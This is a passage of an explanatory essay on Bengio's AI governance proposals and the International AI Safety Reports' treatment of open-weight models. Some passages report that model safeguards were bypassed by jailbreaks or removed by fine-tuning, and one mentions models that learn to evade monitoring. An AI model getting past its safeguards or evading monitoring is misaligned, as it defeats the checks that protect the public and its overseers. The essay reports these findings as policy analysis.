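His alternative is several owners who can check one another. In his July 2023 testimony, Bengio proposed a network of secure, non-profit laboratories in different countries, under multilateral oversight. He thought independent teams with different ideas would do better than one central laboratory. At the hearing, he suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If one of the governments stopped being democratic, the others would still have powerful AI of their own.

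By December he was calling for several government-funded non-profit frontier labs, spread across liberal democracies and sharing information. Their boards might include civil society groups, independent academics and representatives of other countries. If one lab's AI fell into the wrong hands or escaped control, the other labs could help defend against it. He later proposed, in his 2024 essay, giving trusted researchers supervised access to systems that private companies build.

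These proposals are a serious answer to the danger of a single owner. They do less for small companies, independent researchers and countries outside the network, because supervised access depends on someone else's permission and a downloaded copy can't be taken away. More laboratories would also give thieves more places to steal weights from. Bengio accepts that risk to avoid depending on a single institution, but he has not said how many laboratories would be too many.

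Money is another obstacle. Russell told the senators in 2023 that investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into start-ups working on human-level AI, and that no government agency could match that. LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded in 2025 to build trustworthy AI, is the closest thing to one of the laboratories he proposes. It has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Training a frontier model would cost billions, according to 80,000 Hours. For now, restrictions on open release would therefore leave the best models with the private companies whose power Bengio wants to limit.

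### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the nuclear model more completely. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including licences and bans on open weights. They would rather make society resilient by strengthening its defences where attackers do harm, for example by patching software.

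Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is brittle, because a single leak can leave a society unprepared if it relies on keeping AI away from dangerous people. Bengio's proposals largely answer this, since he never relied on restriction alone. He told the senators that no regulation would be perfect, and asked for heavy investment in countermeasures. In his written testimony he also called for monitoring biotechnology companies, and in the FAQ he suggested making it harder for unregistered people to order synthetic DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor could support measures like these without accepting the rest of his programme.

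They also argue that nonproliferation reduces competition and leaves many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them. The network of labs is only a partial answer because, although it would encourage different approaches to research, thousands of businesses might still have to build on a handful of licensed systems.

Bengio's answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about enforcement is his least satisfactory. They point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly intrusive measures and unprecedented international cooperation to keep restrictions working. Bengio concedes that cheaper training could defeat chip controls, and he wrote in the FAQ that society must not resort to "Big Brother" surveillance in the name of preventing extinction. But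 he has not explained how a regulator could keep track of dangerous models without intrusive monitoring once many organisations can afford to train them.

Bengio thinks controls can be worthwhile even if they are temporary or incomplete. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the right regulation might make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely to appear, but did not explain how he calculated this. Even a delay of a year or two could be valuable if governments used it to prepare defences. But a short delay is a much more modest aim than the lasting control that the comparison with uranium suggests, and it might not justify an expensive international system.

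Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's effects to spread through society over decades, as those of electricity did, which would give people time to adapt their defences. Bengio most fears a sudden jump in capability that leaves no such time. If AI develops gradually, resilience could provide most of the protection, and strict limits on open weights would be hard to justify. After a sudden jump, the defences might not be ready, and who had the weights would matter a great deal.

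## How do the International AI Safety Reports weigh open-weight models?

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose bans on open weights, yet both worked on the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which Bengio chaired. Kapoor was in the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Hinton and Russell, whose views are closer to Bengio's, were also senior advisers.

The report grew out of an AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ninety-six experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. They summarised research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might reduce them. They recommended no specific policies and wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, minor and major. The companies that reviewed drafts included Anthropic, which sells closed models, and Meta and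 Zhipu (Z.ai), which publish open ones.

According to its disclaimer, the 2025 report does not represent the views of the Chair, any other contributor or any government. The 2026 disclaimer softens this to "necessarily" represent. Bengio had ultimate responsibility for both texts, but neither is a statement of his opinions. The reports are a useful check on his views because people who disagree with him about openness could object to the drafts, though this does not mean that Kapoor or Narayanan endorses every sentence.

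### Seven degrees of openness

The International AI Safety Report that followed the interim report of May 2024 added an eight-page section on open-weight models (section 2.4). It describes seven levels of access to a model. At the first, outsiders cannot use the model. At the second, they can use it through a single app; at the third, they can call it from their own software; and at the fourth, they can fine-tune it on the company's servers. Open-weight models such as Llama 3 are at the fifth level. The last two levels add the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without any.

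The International AI Safety Reports compare open-weight models to Microsoft Word, which people run on their own computers without seeing the source code. They compare fully open models to Firefox and Linux. But the Word analogy understates what users can do, because they can fine-tune an open-weight model to behave differently, which they can't do with Word.

Releasing only a model's weights creates many of the risks of openness but only some of the benefits, because the full benefits also require the data, code and documentation. Some developers attach licences that forbid harmful uses. The experts think these may deter people who fear legal liability, but a licence cannot physically prevent misuse.

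### Benefits and risks

The experts see access as the main benefit of open weights. The computing alone to train Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million, and the experts cite a projection that the most expensive model will cost more than $1 billion to train by 2027. Few companies, universities or governments can afford that, but many can adapt a model that someone else has trained. Speakers of minority languages can improve its performance in their language, and doctors can tune it to write medical notes. Outside researchers can also examine the model more closely than a company's interface allows, which helps them find flaws.

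The experts were less sure that open release weakens the largest companies. It probably helps small firms that build applications, but among firms that train models, it could weaken or strengthen the largest. A company that gives away a popular model may set the industry standard, use other people's improvements for free and recruit engineers who already know its tools. The experts called this uncertainty a key gap in the evidence.

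The International AI Safety Reports cite an estimate that €1 billion invested in open-source software in the EU in 2018 produced an economic impact of €65 billion to €95 billion. They suggest that open-weight AI released under an open-source licence might have a similar effect. That seems optimistic for most open-weight models, which come without the training code and data.

Most of the added risk comes from misuse, such as cyberattacks, chemical weapons research and fake sexual images. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses that closed models share.

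An accidental flaw in a popular open model, such as a bias or security hole, passes into the products that use it. The developer can publish a correction but cannot make anyone install it. However, more people look for flaws in open models, so developers may fix more of them in later releases.

The experts agree with Bengio that nobody can recall an open model. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable of its time, fits on a USB stick. They think takedowns help somewhat, because many casual wrongdoers will give up if a site such as Hugging Face removes a model, though a determined one will find another copy. They also support his reply to Amodei at the 2023 Senate hearing, since governments cannot enforce a watermarking rule on open language models as long as users can remove the watermarks.

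### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The experts report a "high-level consensus" that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models or other technology already allow. They announce no other consensus in section 2.4. Just after citing that section, *Beyond the Binary* describes a broad consensus that future models are highly likely to help people of average expertise create pathogens or automate cyberattacks, a forecast that section 2.4 does not contain.

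Marginal risk can be small for one harm and large for another. In early studies, people with a 2023 chatbot and the internet found information related to bioweapons about as often as people with only the internet, so the chatbots seemed to add little. But several studies found that the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had significantly increased the creation of sexual images of children and non-consenting adults.

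The answer also depends on what the release is compared with. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

GLM-5.2 gives an attacker much more help **than the internet alone**. Someone with a search engine would have to understand and carry out every step, whereas the model worked by itself until it stalled at around step 11. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the model might not get as far in a real one.

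**Compared with existing open models**, GLM-5.2 adds less. On a set of shorter hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was already available, matched Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By that measure, GLM-5.2 moved open models forward by about three months of closed-model progress. V4-Pro was also much cheaper, at about $1.19 per run at the network attack compared with $46 for GLM-5.2, so some attackers might not have switched.

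GLM-5.2 adds almost no capability beyond that of closed models, because Opus 4.6 had already been out for four months. But it lets attackers work without a company monitoring their requests or closing their accounts. How much that helps them depends on how good the closed models' safeguards are, and the evidence is mixed. The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the first report, cited tests in which attackers who had ten attempts got past the safeguards of major models about half the time.

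In more recent tests, closed models' safeguards were harder to defeat. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and tested only simple attacks.

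The choice of baseline could decide whether a regulator restricts an open model. Open models trail the best closed ones, so a regulator who always compared the two would rarely find a new capability to object to. The models that closed-model companies released would then in effect determine how dangerous an open model was allowed to be.

Comparing each open model only with the previous one creates a different problem, because many small increases in risk can compound into a large one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a serious attack starts at 1% and that each of 24 releases raises it by a tenth of its current level. The first release adds 0.1 percentage points, and even the last adds less than one. But the final chance is 1% × 1.1^24, or nearly 10%. A regulator might approve all 24 models without ever agreeing to a nearly tenfold increase.

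The experts called this the "boiling frog" problem, and wrote that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk is tolerable. This is close to Bengio's idea of a threshold, though neither he nor the experts gave a number. The experts also pointed out that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor hope to achieve through resilience. But most research at the time did not measure the marginal risk of open models.

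### The updates of November 2025 and February 2026

By November 2025 there was more evidence of misuse. The Key Update reported that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual images of children. People had also fine-tuned many open models to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards.

Progress on safeguards was poor. Developers had tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but other researchers could reverse this by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering the training data looked more robust, but the International AI Safety Report still called the methods for protecting open models immature. It also noted a benefit of open models, which is that closed-model companies frequently adopt safety practices from them.

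The second full report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February with guidance from more than 100 experts. It moves open-weight models from the chapter on risks to the one on risk management. The report's scope was narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI, and its section on open-weight models no longer discusses competition between companies. According to that section, the main gap in the evidence is whether technical safeguards on open models work in the real world.

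The findings on safeguards were somewhat better than in November. Filtering harmful examples out of the training data could prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it might also remove useful abilities. OpenAI reported that hostile fine-tuning had not brought its gpt-oss models up to the company's thresholds for high capability, but this may reflect the models' limited abilities as much as their safeguards. The report also warned that it was still hard to test how well any safeguard would hold.

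The reports also covered the theft of closed models. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, but research suggested that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Two statements in the 2026 report come close to Bengio's position. The report says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. It also says that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before releasing them, with extra tests because attackers can fine-tune the models. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, but this second statement comes very close to one. It is still weaker than Bengio's proposal, under which developers would have to convince a regulator that the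 model was safe.

### How far behind are open models?

The reports' estimates of the gap between open and closed models quickly became outdated. Epoch AI, a research institute, has measured the gap in general ability and, more recently, in hacking. Its latest estimate for hacking is in Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. The most recent estimate of the general gap is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka.

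| Date of estimate | Source | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI, cited in *Beyond the Binary* | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| November 2025 | Key Update | General | Less than a year |
| February 2026 | 2026 report | General | Less than a year in the text, about a year in a chart caption |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
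| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days |

These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend. Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model to match the score of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and had grown to 93 by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had equally good private models earlier, in which case the true gap is longer.

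It is less clear that the gap is still shrinking, as the Key Update reported it was. On Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, while DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release and Kimi K3 was 95. In hacking, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch's later estimate is no lower. Bengio's April 2026 figure of about six months fits the hacking estimates well but is too long for the best open model on Raschka's index.

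For Bengio's argument, how capable open models are matters more than how far they trail closed ones, because open models that stay a few months behind still eventually reach each dangerous capability. According to Fasano and colleagues, this has already happened with hacking. They judged in September that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos five months earlier, had strong capabilities for building complete cyberattacks without human help. In those months, the defenders Anthropic had given Mythos to found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This somewhat supports Scott Alexander's view that a lead gives defenders time to prepare, although they still have to fix the vulnerabilities they find.

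### Where Bengio goes beyond the reports

In 2025, Bengio presented that year's report in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. He said that open release was not "a black and white thing", because open weights speed up research, including safety research, and his own group was using the leading open models. He said open weights also have a positive political effect by sharing power "in a way".

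The reports clearly support the first of these benefits. They support the second only in part, since open weights give more people access to AI but may not reduce the largest developers' market dominance. Bengio expressed a similar doubt in his 2024 essay.

Bengio told the audience that once open models have dangerous capabilities, it is "impossible to prevent bad actors from using them". The reports support his reasons but are less absolute about whether misuse can be prevented. The International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and its main concern is highly motivated attackers.

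Bengio then repeated a warning that he said was "not written here". Someone who wants humanity to disappear, he said, could instruct a very powerful model to pursue goals opposed to ours. He added that models that powerful had not yet been released. The reports' sections on open weights do not assess this scenario. Their closest warning is that if a model has learned to evade monitoring, the products that use it will inherit the ability.

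Bengio also draws a different conclusion from uncertainty than the reports do. Speaking of loss of control in general, he argued that when a harm would be extreme and its probability is unknown, people should apply the precautionary principle and hold back until they know more. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio thinks acting too late is much worse, but the reports leave governments to judge which mistake to risk.

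The reports also leave open whether to license powerful models or let a regulator decide on their release. The International AI Safety Report 2025 states that there is "no single correct answer" on regulating open weights, because governments have different priorities. The International AI Safety Report 2026 still treats it as an open question whether some open models should face stricter rules or be exempt from some, and finds it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies a model to do harm.

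Bengio publicly separates his role as the report's chair from his role as a researcher. When the 2026 report came out, he told Transformer, in the interview *Yoshua Bengio*, that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Speaking as a researcher, he then argued that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, as it had been with nuclear weapons.
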